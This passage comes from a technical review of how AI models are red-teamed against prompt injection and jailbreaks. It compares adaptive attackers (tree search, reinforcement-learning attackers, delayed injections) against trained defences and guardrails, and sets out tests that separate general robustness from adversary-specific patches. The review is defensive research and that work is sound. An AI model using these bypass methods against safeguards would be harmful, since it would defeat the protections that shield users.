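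They first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks that they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. All of these involved tools that were absent from the training data. The success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. Then they optimized new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, with these results:

| Tool under attack | Method | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
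| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email (in training) | Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | Tree search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Actor-critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Beam search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive attacks they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is. The replay and the new attacks used different tools, so the difference between 18% and 94.6% isn't an exact measure of the robustness gap. The calendar results are a cleaner comparison because the model and scenario stayed the same. The model looked perfectly secure under beam search and almost defenceless under tree search.

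The training reduced attack success rates by an average of 47 percentage points over the six comparisons, and some of the largest reductions were for the held-out calendar tool. But tree search needed no more queries than before to find its best attack. In the calendar scenario, it used 2,160 queries against Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0.

Overfitting may be only part of the explanation. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater ability offset part of the training's benefit against attacks in ordinary language, because a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. They also found that the training worked well when combined with another defence. Adding a warning not to reveal private information after the untrusted text cut tree search's success rate on the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning,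 the attack succeeded 10.8% of the time against the older Gemini 2.0.

Like the attackers in this study, GPT-Red could revise its attacks against the finished model, but OpenAI's results can't be compared directly with the study's. Shi and colleagues scored each method by its most successful injection, after a search that often used thousands of queries. OpenAI averaged over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the failures before a success. Gemini 2.5 would look considerably more robust if it were scored OpenAI's way than it does in the table.

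Tree search had contributed to Gemini 2.5's training data, so it was not a new type of attacker either. It found new weaknesses because it started its search over. This shows that a training adversary can still expose failures when it adapts, so GPT-Red's low success rate against GPT-5.6 is better evidence than replaying old attacks would be.

### Tests from outside OpenAI

The most direct outside comparison comes from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, whose system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect prompt injections (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, tools and graphical interfaces. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against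 GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against the previous model, GPT-5.5.

So the steady improvement that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red almost disappears between these two models when the attacks come from elsewhere. The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models also reverses:

| Model | Success per attempt in OpenAI's test with GPT-Red | Success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
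| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna was the most robust of the three against GPT-Red and by far the least robust against Gray Swan's attacks. We would expect this if the smaller models had learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks in particular but had not learned the more general skill of telling an outsider's instructions from the user's. The differences in OpenAI's column are less than one percentage point, however, and may only be noise. Still, GPT-Red's low success rate against Luna did not predict how Luna would do against other attacks.

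The lack of progress from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol may have other causes. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so much of the benefit may have come earlier. The benchmark's scenarios also differ from OpenAI's, and Anthropic published the comparison in a document about its own model, which ranked first with 2.0%. On a single attempt, Sol failed 3.1% of the time, close to the 3.77% that OpenAI reported against GPT-Red, so OpenAI's figure is not obviously too favourable. But it is uncertain how much of Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 extends to attacks other than GPT-Red's.

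GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks in OpenAI's replay but failed on some of Gray Swan's. This difference is also surprising, since neither set of attacks could adapt to the model. OpenAI's replay included only attacks through function calling, while Gray Swan's benchmark also covers coding and graphical interfaces, which may explain the difference.

OpenAI has kept using GPT-Red. 鲍's Chinese news report on OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives GPT-6 Sol's robustness as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. For the smaller GPT-6 Luna, the figures are 99.79% and 95.80%. Scores on the direct test can barely rise any further. If the indirect test is the same as before, Luna's failure rate on it rose from 2.94% to 4.20%, while Sol's fell from 3.77% to 2.87%.

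A benchmark from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, suggests that OpenAI's newer models have also improved against other attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* inserts attacks based on real incidents into long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds. The attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases (±6.7 points) against GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.6% (±3.8 points) against GPT-6 Astra. The drop is much too large to be chance, but it can't be credited to GPT-Red alone. GPT-6 Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in many other ways, and the attacks succeeded in only 10.0% of cases against Claude Opus 5, which OpenAI did not train.

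Neither outside benchmark let an attacker study GPT-5.6 and adapt to it. A public competition would come closer, and Gray Swan opened one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsor it, but OpenAI does not. The public contest uses models with their extra safeguards switched on, so a low success rate could come from the safeguards rather than the training.

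## Research defences tested by attackers they had not trained against

GPT-5.6's outside benchmarks used attacks that could not adapt to it. Many published research defences have faced harder tests, because other researchers can download them, or rebuild them from a paper, and attack the finished system at length. In 2025, researchers did this to twelve defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In 2026, teams that train an attacker and a defender together reported much lower success rates for attacks not used in training. These results are compatible because the attackers differed greatly in how many attempts they had and whether they could learn from a failure.

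### Twelve published defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of them, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers thought those rates came from weak tests, which either replayed old attacks or ran generic attack programs with little computation. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they expected to work best and adapted it to that defence.

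The defences faced four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, like the image attacks described earlier. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. The third was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attempts. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people who tried to hijack agents in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

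| Defence | How it works | Automated attacker | New success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized safety instruction | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
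| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out suspicious text | Search | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

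The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Zhan, Fang and colleagues had earlier reported a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign matter most here because their developers trained them on attacks. Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama-3.3 70B, and Nasr and colleagues attacked both models, so the results can be compared before and after retraining. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against the original model and 5% against Meta-SecAlign (the paper gives 2% elsewhere). Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search succeeded 100% and 96% of the time, respectively. Training therefore lowered the fixed attack's success rate by 30 percentage points, but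 the adaptive search's by only four.

It did raise the median number of queries before the attacker's first success from 14 to 37, not counting tasks where the search failed.

Nasr and colleagues compare this failure with that of image classifiers trained against FGSM. They write that only training that optimizes new attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against attacks in the space it searches.

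### What the new attacks cost

The search could send up to 800 queries per task, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The reinforcement-learning attacker ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case and learned from the results. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so they did not limit the attacker to the resources an ordinary criminal might have. A 96% success rate therefore doesn't mean that 96% of real attempts would succeed.

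The high success rates also depend on the model being defended. With no added defence, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks against GPT-5 Mini and 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 58 and 13 queries respectively. Adding Spotlighting to GPT-5 Mini lowered the rate to 47%. Nasr and colleagues expect that several searches running in parallel would succeed much more often, but they did not test this.

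As a group, people did better than the search. At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both attacked, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the contestants, because hundreds of them might try a scenario that the search tried once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one beat the search, with 75%, and two did worse. The contest also tested each defence with only one combination of user task and attacker's goal. Still, the search missed weaknesses that people found, so even its high success rates can understate how vulnerable a defence is.

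Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group of defences, in which agents plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, so an injection can't add a new action. The attack would have failed against these agents in most of the chosen scenarios, but they can't do tasks where the next step depends on what they read.

### Three systems that keep the attacker learning

Co-training answers the criticism that defenders learn from a fixed set of attacks. Three systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

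*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a guardrail, a separate model that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before it reaches a chatbot. The attacker is a program that picks and combines jailbreak strategies from a collection, based on how the target responds. The collection grew from 50 strategies to 200 over the guardrail's 20 rounds of training.

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) train an agent to resist prompt injection. In each round, they run a search for injections that the current agent still obeys, favouring those that let it carry on normally for several steps before it goes wrong. They then train the agent on these injections, with separate rewards for refusing the injection and for advancing the user's task.

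*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoSafety, a defence that leaves the protected model unchanged. A small defence model looks up similar past attacks and writes a short warning in front of each prompt. It can also act as a guardrail and block the prompt.

CoDeL's experiments show why the attacker should keep changing during training. When Yang and colleagues trained the agent only on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate in training fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually to zero, but attacks still succeeded 9.7% of the time on AgentDojo's test tasks. With a changing attacker, the success rate ended at 3.2% in training and was 4.2% on the test tasks.

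### Attackers from the same family tree

Qi and colleagues saved the attacker and the guardrail at seven stages, as the collection of strategies grew from 50 to 200 in steps of 25. They ran every attacker against every guardrail, making 49 pairings, with up to 60 queries per harmful request. Later attackers did better against early guardrails. For example, the attacker with 150 strategies beat the guardrail from the 50-strategy stage on 84% of requests. Later guardrails were better at resisting early attackers, so training had not removed their resistance to old attacks. Newly developed attackers still found weaknesses, however.

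KataGo's nine rounds showed the same pattern. The attackers here were also all related, since each started from the same 50 strategies and used the same program to choose among them. The table therefore can't show how the guardrail would perform against an attacker built differently.

LatentDojo, CoDeL's set of mined attacks, is only a little more independent. To build it, Yang and colleagues froze a defender and let their attack search improve against it until the search's success rate had risen from 27.3% to 66.2%. They kept 132 attack scenarios. The finished CoDeL agent had never trained on these attacks, and they succeeded less often against it than against the other three defences in the comparison.

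The agent had not seen these attacks before, but the search that found them had the same structure and the same preference for delayed attacks as the one CoDeL trained against. The other three defences had not trained against a similar search. Like the cross-play test with simulated robots, LatentDojo uses attacks that had adapted to a different defender, but its attacks do not come from a held-out family.

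### Kinds of attack kept out of training

DARWIN includes a proper test on held-out attack families. Qi and colleagues kept whole families out of both the attacker's development and the guardrail's training. They distinguished the families by how the attacks work, not by their wording, and checked by hand for near-duplicates. They then generated one fixed set of test prompts from 30 strategies in these families and 100 harmful requests.

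| Guardrail | Held-out attacks that got through |
| --- | --- |
| DARWIN at the 50-strategy stage | 54% |
| DARWIN at the 200-strategy stage | 26% |
| Final stage, attacker developed without feedback from the guardrail | 38% |
| Final stage, attacker limited to 50 strategies | 49% |

The guardrail had never seen these families, so the drop from 54% to 26% is good evidence that its training generalized. On nine public benchmarks of harmful prompts, the full system caught 95.0% and the version without feedback caught 91.7%, a difference of 3.3 points, compared with 12 points on the held-out families. The finished guardrail still let through about a quarter of the held-out attacks, even though nobody had adapted them to it.

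EvoSafety's main test compares two attack methods that had contributed to the attacker's library with a third, Jailbreak-R1, that had not. All the test prompts had already succeeded against the unprotected model. With the defence adding warnings, 6.5% of prompts from the two contributing methods succeeded, compared with 18.1% from Jailbreak-R1, averaged over three protected models.

That looks like overfitting, but Jailbreak-R1's prompts may simply be harder to stop. TriPlay-RL, the best competing defence in the study, also did worse on them: 26.1% got through, compared with 17.7% for the other two methods. EvoSafety's advantage over TriPlay-RL fell from 11.2 percentage points on familiar methods to 8.0 on the unfamiliar one, so roughly 70% of it remained. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried several methods from a part of the library they had kept out of training. On average,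 7.4% of those attacks succeeded, close to the rate for familiar methods.

Used as a guardrail, EvoSafety blocked 98.8% of Jailbreak-R1's prompts and every prompt from the familiar methods. Zhang and colleagues raised the Jailbreak-R1 figure to almost 100% by adding current attack prompts to the defence's memory, but this meant the attacks were no longer strictly unseen.

A guardrail can also score well by blocking too much. EvoSafety passed nearly all of the harmless prompts in its test, but these were maths and general-knowledge questions, which don't look like attacks. DARWIN's tests included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and its guardrail passed 80.0% of them. When Qi and colleagues removed harmless prompts from its training, the guardrail caught more harmful prompts but passed only 25.0% of the harmless requests that resemble them.

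### Meta-SecAlign as a measure of the attackers

Yang and colleagues also tested CoDeL on two suites of attacks, AutoDojo and ASPI, which they describe as adapting to the defence under test. Attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, the lowest rates among the defences compared. These are CoDeL's most relevant results, because the attacks came from other teams and could respond to the finished agent, but they are weaker evidence of robustness if the attacks were weak.

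Meta-SecAlign gives a rough idea, because several teams have attacked it.

| Attack on Meta-SecAlign | Size of the defended model | Success rate | Tested by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 70B | 2% or 5% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Genetic search, about 250 attempts | 8B | 12.5% | He and colleagues |
| ASPI | 7B or 8B, retrained | 17.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| AutoDojo | 7B or 8B, retrained | 18.9% | Yang and colleagues |
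| PISmith, trained against the model | 8B | 87% | Yin and colleagues |
| Search, up to 800 queries | 70B | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |

The same defence method looks nearly secure or nearly useless depending on the attacker. The rows also use different tasks and different versions of the model, PISmith's figure is for single attempts, and Yang and colleagues retrained Meta-SecAlign on their own data. But differences of this size suggest that AutoDojo and ASPI, as Yang and colleagues ran them, were far weaker than the strongest attacks now available. CoDeL allowed fewer than half as many AutoDojo attacks as Meta-SecAlign did, which is a real improvement against that attacker, but its 8.1% is little guide to what PISmith or an 800-query search would achieve.

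### Co-trained defenders that met a stronger attacker

Qi and colleagues also attacked four released defenders produced by co-training. Three come from MAGIC, which alternates between training an attacker and a defender by reinforcement learning. The fourth comes from Lifelong Safety Alignment (LSA), which trains its attacker on records of successful jailbreaks and its defender on the resulting attacks. Both methods retrain the chatbot instead of adding a guardrail. DARWIN's attacker could make up to 60 queries per request.

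| Released defender | Requests on which the attack succeeded | Average queries per request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 2.8 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 6.3 |
| MAGIC, Llama3.1-8B | 97% | 12.5 |
| LSA | 92% | 20.6 |

Co-training did not make these models secure. It may still have helped, but the comparison can't show whether it did, because it doesn't include the same models before co-training. The attacker is also strong against models that were not co-trained. On one benchmark, it succeeded on 93.7% of requests against GPT-5.5, with an average of 18.4 queries, and on 78.2% against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

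The attack probably had an advantage against two of the MAGIC models as well, because Qi and colleagues kept a new strategy only if it succeeded at least 80% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The attack broke the two MAGIC defenders built on Qwen2.5 fastest. They may have inherited weaknesses from the original Qwen2.5 models that MAGIC's training did not remove.

DARWIN competes with both methods, so its developers have a reason to present them as weak. But two of DARWIN's researchers, Tianhang Zheng and Chaochao Lu, had also worked on MAGIC, so the attackers weren't all outsiders.

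### Attempts, access and the choice of attack

The number of attempts explains much of the difference between the low rates and the high ones. DARWIN's 26% on held-out families is the share of individual prompts that got through. Repeated attempts would raise that rate, as they did in Gray Swan's tests. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed for 95% of requests, though real attempts are not independent.

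Jain, Hartmann and Li show in *Adaptive Adversaries* that an attacker's first attempt can reveal little about how secure an agent is. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which a language model attacks an agent over several rounds and changes its approach after seeing the agent's responses. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0% and 1%, so a developer who tested only that turn would have considered almost all the defenders secure.

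But not every released defender took a large budget to break. The smallest MAGIC model failed after fewer than three queries per request on average. DARWIN's attacker carried what it had learned about a target from one request to the next, though, so by the end of a test it was drawing on many more queries to that defender than the average per request.

An attacker's access to the defender matters less. Against MELON, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with the paper and the code. The reward for their reinforcement-learning attackers also used the probabilities that the defended model gave to the attacker's target text, which many commercial services don't reveal. But DARWIN's attacker succeeded using only the defenders' responses, and contestants in the human competition succeeded without knowing which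 defence they faced, or whether there was one.

The choice of attack can change the result even when the attacker's budget and access stay the same. Yang and colleagues rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's injections by hand so that each looked like a normal part of the agent's work and took effect a few steps later. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the targeted tool the same, and did not adapt the attacks to the defences tested. Successful attacks rose from 3 to 10 of the 48 against Meta-SecAlign, from 7 to 16 against PIGuard, and from 4 to 26 against a guardrail called TSGuard.

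A team that picks its own unseen attacks can therefore make its test easier or harder without meaning to. Jailbreak-R1, the attacker EvoSafety had not trained against, succeeded 27.5% of the time on average against five unprotected models, while EvoSafety's own attacker succeeded 92.8% of the time. Testing only on prompts that had already worked removes the weakest ones, but those prompts had worked against a model without the defence, and none came from an attacker that had failed against EvoSafety and tried again.

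DARWIN's developers also have not tested its guardrail against an outside attacker who could study its responses. The guardrail began as Qwen3Guard, which DARWIN's attacker beat on 99.7% of requests with fewer than three queries each. Results on the held-out families show that training improved it, but the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked much safer before an attacker could study their responses.

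## How to tell general robustness from a patch

In all seven cases, a defender scored higher against an adversary after training on its attacks. In most of them, a different attacker then did far more damage than that score would lead one to expect. The last column below gives the most likely way the test lost its validity.

| Case | Tested by | Attacks reused in training | New attacker | Result | Why the old score misled |
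| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image classifiers | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | A one-step attack | Many small steps, same budget | 0.0% accuracy | Training blocked the attack's search |
| Simulated robots | Vinitsky and colleagues | One learned disturbance per robot | Disturbances from other training runs | Extremely poor scores | The robot adapted to particular moves |
| Humanoid runner | Gleave and colleagues | One adversarial blocker | A blocker trained against the retrained runner | Blocker won 88% of games | The runner adapted to particular moves |
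| KataGo | Tseng and colleagues | Nine successive attackers | An attacker trained separately against the final network | Attacker won 81% of games | The network adapted, and related attackers missed weaknesses |
| Small language models | He and colleagues | One red-teamer's injections | A fixed attack and two searches | Up to 47.5% of selected tasks hijacked | Probably adaptation to a few repeated strategies |
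| GPT-5.6 Sol | Wallace and colleagues, then Gray Swan | GPT-Red's injections | Fixed attacks from outside OpenAI | 20.0% success within 15 attempts | Possibly that GPT-Red was both trainer and tester |
| Meta-SecAlign | Nasr and colleagues | Template-based injections | A search adapted to the defence | 96% success | The model adapted to particular attacks |

Most entries in the last column are judgements. Only the image experiments isolated the cause, by measuring how the gradient changed as the classifier collapsed. Choosing between versions by test score isn't the main problem in any of the seven cases. The nearest example is Pan and Yao's benchmark, which kept the version of each image classifier that did best under ten-step PGD.

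### Comparing gains instead of scores

A robustness gap doesn't prove that training produced a patch. A stronger attacker lowers every defender's score, including the score of a defender whose training worked well. To separate the two explanations, a tester also needs results for the model before adversarial training. Call that model d₀, the trained model d, the training adversary t and the new attacker b. Then compare

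gain against t = J(d, t) − J(d₀, t)

gain against b = J(d, b) − J(d₀, b).

An adversary-specific patch produces a large gain against t and a near-zero or negative gain against b. General robustness produces similar gains against each, even if both models score badly against b. Training simulated robots with ATLA produced general robustness on Ant, where the whole gain carried over to a stronger attack, and a patch on HalfCheetah, where almost none of it did.

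The comparison is fair only if the tester trains a separate new attacker against each model, with the same method and budget. An attacker trained against d alone has learned d's weaknesses but not d₀'s, so using it on both models understates the benefit of d's training.

### Five tests and what each can rule out

The tests below run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
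| --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen attacks from the training adversary | The defender did more than memorize the attacks it saw | Training hasn't fixed even the known weakness |
| Adversaries from other training runs | The defence doesn't depend on one adversary's habits | The defender probably overfitted to its own adversary |
| Held-out attack families | Some of the protection extends to attacks that work differently | Protection stops at the families in training, or the new family is harder to resist |
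| A freshly trained attacker with a stated budget | This method couldn't break the defender at this cost | The worst case is at least this bad, and an attack costs no more than this |
| Independent people | These people couldn't break the defender in the time they had | Outsiders can break it, perhaps in a way the developers hadn't imagined |

Unseen attacks from the training adversary are easy to produce, and a defender that fails against them is not generally robust. Passing is only weak evidence of robustness to strategies that the adversary never uses. Adversaries from other runs add some variety, but they often differ from the original only in their random starting weights, and they learned to beat a different defender.

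A held-out attack family tests something new only if its attacks work differently from those in training. Evaluators have to decide where one family ends and the next begins, and the test is easier if they count similar attacks as separate families. Most tests of this kind also use fixed attacks, which aren't adapted to the defense.

A tester who uses a freshly trained attacker should say in what sense it is adaptive, because He and colleagues point out that researchers use the word for two different abilities. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works and designs around it, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker revises its attack after seeing each response. A strong test needs an attacker with both abilities, but some attackers have only one. For example, the searches that He and colleagues ran against their own defence were only iterative-adaptive.

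Human testers are the best way to find attacks that the developers didn't anticipate. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving these testers full details of the defence, and advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand and to release code that others can easily query. How strongly a pass supports a claim of general robustness depends on how many people tried to break the defence, how skilled they were and what they stood to gain.

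An old attack method that can restart its search may be a harder test than a new family of fixed attacks. When Google DeepMind restarted its tree search against Gemini 2.5, the search succeeded in 94.6% of cases on one tool, even though the same method had helped produce the training data.

### Checking for a weak attacker

A defence can pass any of these tests because the attacker was weak. The simplest check is to run the same attacker against an undefended model. If the attacker fails there too, its failure against the defence is not evidence of robustness.

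Czempin and Gleave ran this check in Simple Push, a game with a hidden target. When the attacker controlled the player who had to find the target, it needed about 20 million training steps to match that player's normal score, and after 50 million it was only slightly ahead. When it controlled the other player, it scored almost twice as much as a normal opponent. They tested their defence against the second attacker. Against the first, both the defended and the undefended policies would have looked secure.

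More computation should also help the attacker, at least at first. If an attack gets weaker with extra steps or queries, its search is probably faulty. If the extra computation makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the attack may have reached the defense's real limit or its search may just be stuck.

Running the attack again from several starting points helps to show whether the defender is robust or the attacker got stuck. If all the runs level off at about the same success rate, the limit is more likely to be real, though runs that share a method can share its faults. If even one run breaks the defender, the tester should report that result and say how much the runs disagreed. Three of the nine KataGo defenders looked secure because their attackers had got stuck, and a later attacker beat all three. Results can also vary between defenders trained in the same way.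 Czempin and Gleave trained three attackers against each of five defenders per setting, and in Laser Tag some self-play defenders were much harder to exploit than others.

An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse than one with less. Tramèr and colleagues detected a masked gradient partly because adversarial images computed on another network fooled their classifier more often than images computed from the classifier's own weights. Testers can also loosen the threat model. An attack that can change every pixel by any amount should succeed almost every time, and if it doesn't, the test has a bug.

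Software can do part of this work for attacks that follow gradients. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, propose six automatic indicators that an attack has failed to search properly, and a procedure for applying the right fix. They tested these on more than 15 models in three application areas. Two of the faults they catalogued had not been reported before and had affected many popular attack programs and published evaluations.

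Finally, someone has to read the successful attacks, as Nasr and colleagues did for all of theirs, because an automated grader is often a language model that an attack can fool. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. Such successes make a defender look weaker than it is, and training on them teaches it to satisfy the grader.

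### Cost-to-break curves

A single success rate doesn't show how many resources the attacker used. Testers can plot the attacker's success rate against those resources, measured in training steps, queries, processor time or money. They draw one curve for the undefended model and another for the defended one, using the same attack method. If the defended curve has the same shape but lies further to the right, the defence has increased the resources an attack needs, and the horizontal distance between the curves shows by how much. If the defended curve levels off at a lower success rate, additional resources have stopped helping this particular attacker.

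Tseng and colleagues drew such curves for Go. Their separately trained attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computation to beat the final network at 1,024 visits per move as at 256. Most of the increase came from the training games, which take about four times as much computation to play when the defender uses four times as many visits. An increase in the computation needed for an attack can therefore reflect how much computation the defender uses more than how well it resists attack. Tseng and colleagues also counted the 164 GPU-days used to produce the attacker's starting point. Leaving out such earlier work understates the computation an attack required.

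An attacker can stop finding new attacks while the agent is still vulnerable to others. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 try to steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios, running each attacker three times, and plotted successes against how much text each had generated. The two made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A tester with only GPT-5.5 might have mistaken its plateau for the agent's true level of robustness.

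The curve should also include tasks that the attacker never breaks, recorded as needing more than the whole budget. Averaging over only the successful attacks leaves out the hardest tasks and can make a better defence appear easier to break.

How hard a defence must be to break depends on its use. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure by cryptographic standards if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day. But for an agent that books restaurant tables, a day of cluster time may cost more than any attacker could gain.

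### Lost performance and blanket refusal

A defender that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so testers should also count the ordinary tasks it finishes with and without an attack, as He and colleagues did. In a game, the equivalent check is a match against normal opponents. One of the runners that Gleave and colleagues retrained could no longer play against them.

Filters also need a test on harmless inputs that look like attacks. Qi and colleagues built a guardrail that let through nearly every prompt from six collections of ordinary harmless prompts, but it did worse on this harder test, even though they had trained it on harmless prompts disguised in the same ways as the harmful ones.

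Most filters have an adjustable threshold, and a stricter setting blocks more attacks and more harmless inputs. Comparing two filters by attack success rate is fair only if both block about the same share of harmless inputs.

### A constructed example: two delivery robots

The following example is invented, including all its numbers.

A walking robot carries parcels across a warehouse. A learned policy controls its joints, and separate, hand-written safety code lowers the robot to the floor if it leans more than 15 degrees. Under the threat model, an attacker can push the robot with up to 20 newtons of force at any moment but can't change the safety code. The score is the number of parcels delivered in 100 attempts, so a fall and a safety stop both count as failures.

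Two teams retrain the same original policy. Team A uses one learned adversary, which pushes in a steady rhythm. Team B uses that adversary too, but mixes in four others and varies the floor's friction and the weight of the parcels. Testers then try four attackers:

- the training adversary that both teams used
- an adversary from another training run
- a hand-written program that pushes and suddenly lets go, a type of attack that neither team used
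- a new attacker, trained for 50 million steps against each frozen policy in turn

| Policy | No attack | Training adversary | Adversary from another run | Push and release | Freshly trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97 | 30 | 34 | 41 | 22 |
| A | 96 | 94 | 71 | 38 | 19 |
| B | 93 | 82 | 79 | 70 | 64 |

Policy A delivers 12 more parcels than B against the training adversary, and a team that looked only at that column would choose it. Against the freshly trained attacker it delivers 45 fewer. The robustness gaps are

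A: 94 − 19 = 75

B: 82 − 64 = 18.

Both are lower bounds, because a better attacker might exist.

Comparing each policy with the original shows how much of its gain carried over to fresh attackers. Against the training adversary, A gained 94 − 30 = 64 deliveries. Against fresh attackers it lost three, a difference that chance could explain in 100 attempts. B gained 52 against the training adversary and 42 against fresh attackers, so about four-fifths of its improvement carried over. In ordinary work, B made four fewer deliveries in 100 than the original, a difference too small to be sure of without more trials.

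Policy A had learned to lean hard into each push. When the new attacker starts a push and lets go, A tips past 15 degrees and the safety code stops it. If 62 of A's 81 failures are safety stops and 19 are falls, a tester who counted only falls would give A a score of 81 and miss the 62 safety stops. The safety code also protects both policies independently of their training, so the testers should repeat the runs in simulation with the code switched off.

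The fresh attacker passes the first check for weakness because it cuts the original policy's deliveries from 97 to 22. Suppose three training runs against B, each from a different starting point, leave it with 64, 66 and 85 deliveries. The testers report 64 and note that one run seems to have got stuck. If B's score was still falling slowly at 50 million steps, they should report that too.

If an attacker toppled B with a push of 40 newtons, the result would be useful to know but would not refute the team's claim, which covered pushes of up to 20 newtons. Carlini and colleagues make the same distinction for image attacks that exceed a defence's stated limits.

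### What happens when a test set is reused

Choosing between versions by a test score is a milder form of reuse than training on the test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview of two 2015 papers, explain when it goes wrong. An analyst has a sample of n examples and asks m questions about the population they came from, such as how accurate a given classifier is. The analyst wants every answer to be within τ of the truth. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the necessary sample size grows only as

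log m / τ².

If each question can depend on earlier answers and the analyst receives exact sample averages, the sample size needed can grow in proportion to the number of questions, m. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 then multiplies the sample size needed by 100 instead of two.

Accidental patterns in the sample cause the problem. Dwork and colleagues simulated data with 10,000 random attributes and labels chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, and kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the held-out set but 50% on new data.

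One remedy, borrowed from differential privacy, limits how much the analyst can learn about the held-out set. Differential privacy adds noise to answers so that no single person's record affects them much. If every answer gets independent noise, the necessary sample grows roughly as the square root of the number of questions. Thresholdout, a procedure that needs less data, compares the training score with the held-out score. If they are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out score with noise added. It does this a fixed number of times and then stops answering. The analyst can therefore ask an enormous number of questions, provided that few of them expose overfitting.

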